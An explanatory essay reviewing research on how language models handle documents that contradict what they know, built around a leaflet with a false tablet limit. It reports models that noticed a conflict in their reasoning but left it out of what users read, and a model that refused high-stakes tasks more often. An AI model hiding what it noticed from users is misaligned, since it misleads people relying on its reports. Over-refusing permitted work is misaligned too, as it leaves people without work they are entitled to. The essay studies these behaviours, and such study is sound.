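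In a separate multiple-choice test, the models wrote a justification of two to four sentences before choosing an answer. This test also included items from *FaithEval* and from a collection by Xie and colleagues. Only about a third of the justifications flagged the conflict. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen mentioned it much more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, so they sometimes noticed the conflict but left it out of what the user would read. Claude, however, flagged more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning.

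Every model was much more likely to keep its own answer when it flagged the conflict. Flagging may not have caused the better answer, since a model that is sure of a fact is more likely both to mention it and to stick with it. In the most common failure, the model gave the false answer with no sign that it had another. Gemini and Qwen also sometimes flagged the conflict but still gave the false answer. That counts as a failure in this study, but it would be the right response in the leaflet case with an instruction to use only the document.

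On the realistic tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. A limit of 18 tablets of a very common drug is probably easy to catch. A limit of 10 would be harder to catch, and so would an error about a rare drug, although a patient is also less likely to catch either one. The result is partly circular because the same five models rated how plausible the documents were. Experts in each field might have rated them differently.

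None of these prompts told the models to use only the document, so the figures are a baseline for disclosure. The instruction could easily make disclosure rarer. In a small test by Lai and Huang, o4-mini had room to explain itself and was asked to state what it knew and whether the passage agreed. The test used 31 questions where the model had known the answer but had given the false one under Verify. It gave the false answer again in 27 cases, and its responses didn't mention the earlier answer or flag a conflict. The questions were chosen because the model had already failed on them, so the rate would be lower on a fair sample. Still, the test shows that asking for an explanation isn't always enough.

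### Correcting or refusing

Luo and colleagues found that the two models that flagged the most conflicts on realistic tasks handled them differently. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim, and it had the highest correction rate in all three subjects. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than any other model, and when it did the task, it was less likely than GPT-5.4 to flag the conflict.

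Whether the model should summarize the leaflet with a correction or refuse depends on what happens to the output. If the editor reads it, the summary is more useful than a refusal, because the editor can fix the leaflet and still has the summary. If software prints the output automatically, a note at the bottom may confuse patients by contradicting the summary, or a program may remove it. A refusal would at least stop the process, but it leaves the original leaflet in circulation, and someone in a hurry may paste it into another model that summarizes it as written.

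The line between the two is also less clear than the labels suggest. Luo and colleagues read 74 of the refusals and found only 9 in which the model provided nothing. In other cases it offered a corrected draft, gave the user a list of options, or made the key correction and wrote a revised text. About 60% of the refusals were over clinical accuracy. A refusal that includes a corrected leaflet is much more helpful than its score implies.

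Luo and colleagues expect a well-calibrated model to be less likely to do the task, and more likely to flag a conflict, as the subject gets riskier, the document more authoritative and the stakes higher. None of the five models fully matched this. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude did high-stakes tasks less often than low-stakes ones, and the rate of flagging hardly changed with the stakes.

The expectation about flagging is reasonable when the stakes are higher, but the rest is debatable. A refusal isn't obviously more useful to a hospital that needs a protocol than a protocol with a clear correction. A formal paper with references is ordinarily better evidence than a social media post, so a reader who doesn't know that the paper is false has some reason to trust it more. The model has to work out which documents are false, whereas Luo and colleagues know because they had them written that way.

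### Letting the task decide

Perhaps no single rule is right, and the model should work out what the person needs. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) start from this position in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They write that it is ideal for a model to accept what the prompt states as true in some situations and to stick to what it already knows in others. They suggest that chat assistants should adapt more to a user's beliefs than systems designed to resist misinformation should.

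How well models follow a document already varies with the task, so it makes sense that what they should do with the leaflet's dose of 18 would vary too. A program extracting every dose into a spreadsheet for a pharmacist to check should record 18. A translator should keep the 18 and tell the client about the problem. A patient who asks how many tablets are safe should first be warned about that dose. A novelist who invented the leaflet as the cause of a character's death needs no warning.

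The prompt may not reveal the task. "Summarize this leaflet using only the document" could come from the pharmacist, the patient or the novelist. A model that guesses wrong will either annoy an expert or endanger a patient, and neither can predict which rule the model is applying. Strict faithfulness avoids this problem, which is a large part of its appeal.

Models also respond to cues that have little to do with the task. Du and colleagues gave 18 open models about 66,000 false statements in 19 styles, then asked the models whether the false claim was true and whether the correct one was. Reasonably, the models were less likely to accept that London is the capital of France when the prompt attributed the belief to somebody's brother. But they were unusually likely to accept it when it was written in a tone meant for small children or as a command to remember it, though neither style indicates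 whether the user wants a true answer or one that follows the text. The largest of these models had about 30 billion parameters, so stronger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant cues.

A simpler way to fit the model's behavior to the task is to state in the prompt what the task requires. A developer could write: "Report what the document contains. If a statement looks dangerously wrong, keep it, and after the summary add a note clearly marked as not from the document." This gives the model a rule for the one case that "use only the document" doesn't address. Luo and colleagues used no such instructions, and they leave open how much prompting would help.

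### What OpenAI's published rules cover

The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Its core is a chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when OpenAI, developers and users give conflicting ones.

Ranking instructions helps with some versions of the leaflet case. Suppose the hospital's developer has told a chatbot to use only the leaflet, and a patient asks it whether 18 tablets is really safe. The developer and the patient want different things, so the ranking applies. In the original case, nobody has given a conflicting instruction. The leaflet conflicts with a fact, and a ranking of instructions doesn't settle that by itself. OpenAI's framework also covers instructions that leave details unspecified, which describes the problem better, since the person who wrote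 "use only the document" didn't specify what to do about errors.

An update of August 18, 2026 may provide a more direct rule. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". The announcement doesn't mention user-supplied documents, which are a different case. Someone who asks why 18 tablets is a safe dose has assumed something false, but a person who wants a summary of the leaflet may have assumed nothing about the dose, and may even be looking for mistakes.

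Luo and colleagues complain that developers alone set the defaults for disclosure, and that users have no reliable way to change them other than experimenting with prompts. A hospital could therefore give the same leaflet to three companies' models and get a warning from one, a refusal from another and neither from the third. An update could change any of these results.

### Whether a warning breaks the instruction

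Suppose a model reports the 18 and adds the note about the usual limit. Whether it has obeyed depends on the reading.

| Reply | Answer level | Support level | Ignorance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up to 18 tablets in 24 hours." | passes | passes | could pass |
| "Up to 8 tablets in 24 hours." | fails | fails | fails |
| "Up to 18 tablets in 24 hours. Not from the leaflet: the usual limit is 8." | passes | summary passes, note fails | fails |
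| "I can't summarize this, because the limit looks unsafe." | fails | fails | fails |

The answer-level reading allows the warning, because it depends only on the final answer, and the model has given the leaflet's. The reply still has to make clear which number is the leaflet's. "The limit is 18, or rather 8" would leave a reader with 8, which is the wrong answer when the task is to answer from the leaflet.

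Taken literally, the support-level reading forbids the note, since nothing in the leaflet supports it. The limit is printed on ordinary packets of paracetamol, so it might count as common knowledge, but this reading permits common knowledge only to help a reader understand the document, not to add claims to it. Still, the reading is meant to let a reader trust that what the model attributes to the document is really in it, and a separate, labeled note doesn't interfere with that. It seems fairer to apply the reading to the summary and treat the note as a message about the summary, like a translator's footnote. But if the prompt expressly forbids corrections and disclaimers, as the one by Kochelka and colleagues did, adding the note is plainly disobedient, and the model has to weigh whether the risk to a patient justifies it.

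Some warnings need no outside knowledge. Suppose the leaflet also tells adults to take two tablets at a time, at least four hours apart. That allows six doses a day, or 12 tablets, so a limit of 18 makes no sense. A model can point this out using only the leaflet and some arithmetic, which even the support-level reading permits. A careful model would look for this kind of evidence before turning to what it remembers.

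The ignorance-level reading rules out warnings based on memory, because a model that had never learned the usual limit couldn't give one. That makes it a poor standard for a medical leaflet. It suits backtests, where a model would spoil the forecast by adding "in fact, the share price fell." Even in a backtest, the researcher would rather know if the model remembers the outcome, so they can discard the question before it contaminates the results.

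### How a benchmark should score a warning

Existing tests would score the same warning differently. Ming and colleagues count a reply as correct if it mentions the document's answer, so a reply with both 18 and 8 would pass, although their prompt discourages such a warning by asking for the exact answer. Bi and colleagues, who trained models on pairs of faithful and stubborn answers, fail any reply that also mentions the real answer. On the benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, a response fails if it makes even one informative claim that the prompt doesn't support, so an otherwise perfect summary would probably fail for including the warning.

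The stricter scoring suits some purposes. If a program reads the output and expects one number, an extra number is an error. The score measures whether anything from the model's memory reached the output. It misleads developers who treat it as a measure of how well the model serves a person. Training on it is worse, because the model would learn to leave out warnings.

*FutureBench* has the opposite problem. One of its prompts tells the model to use only the passage and not outside knowledge, but Lai and Huang still record the passage's false answer as false adoption, so a model that obeyed perfectly would get the worst possible score. The label does accurately describe what happened, and they use this condition only as a reference point.

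A better test would score the summary and the note separately. It would check whether the summary reports the document accurately and attributes nothing else to it, and whether the note is true and marked as the model's own. Luo and colleagues come closest. They measured whether a reader can tell the two sources apart, and found that responses did worse on this measure as the documents became more formal.

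The test would also need plenty of documents without errors, because a model could score well on the leaflet just by adding a warning to everything. Luo and colleagues found that their models sometimes flagged conflicts in documents built on the correct answer, though some of those documents may have contained other mistakes. When Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" if the supplied documents disagreed, accuracy on ordinary documents fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. A hospital might accept a few needless warnings to catch one fatal misprint, but the editor will stop reading them if they come too often.
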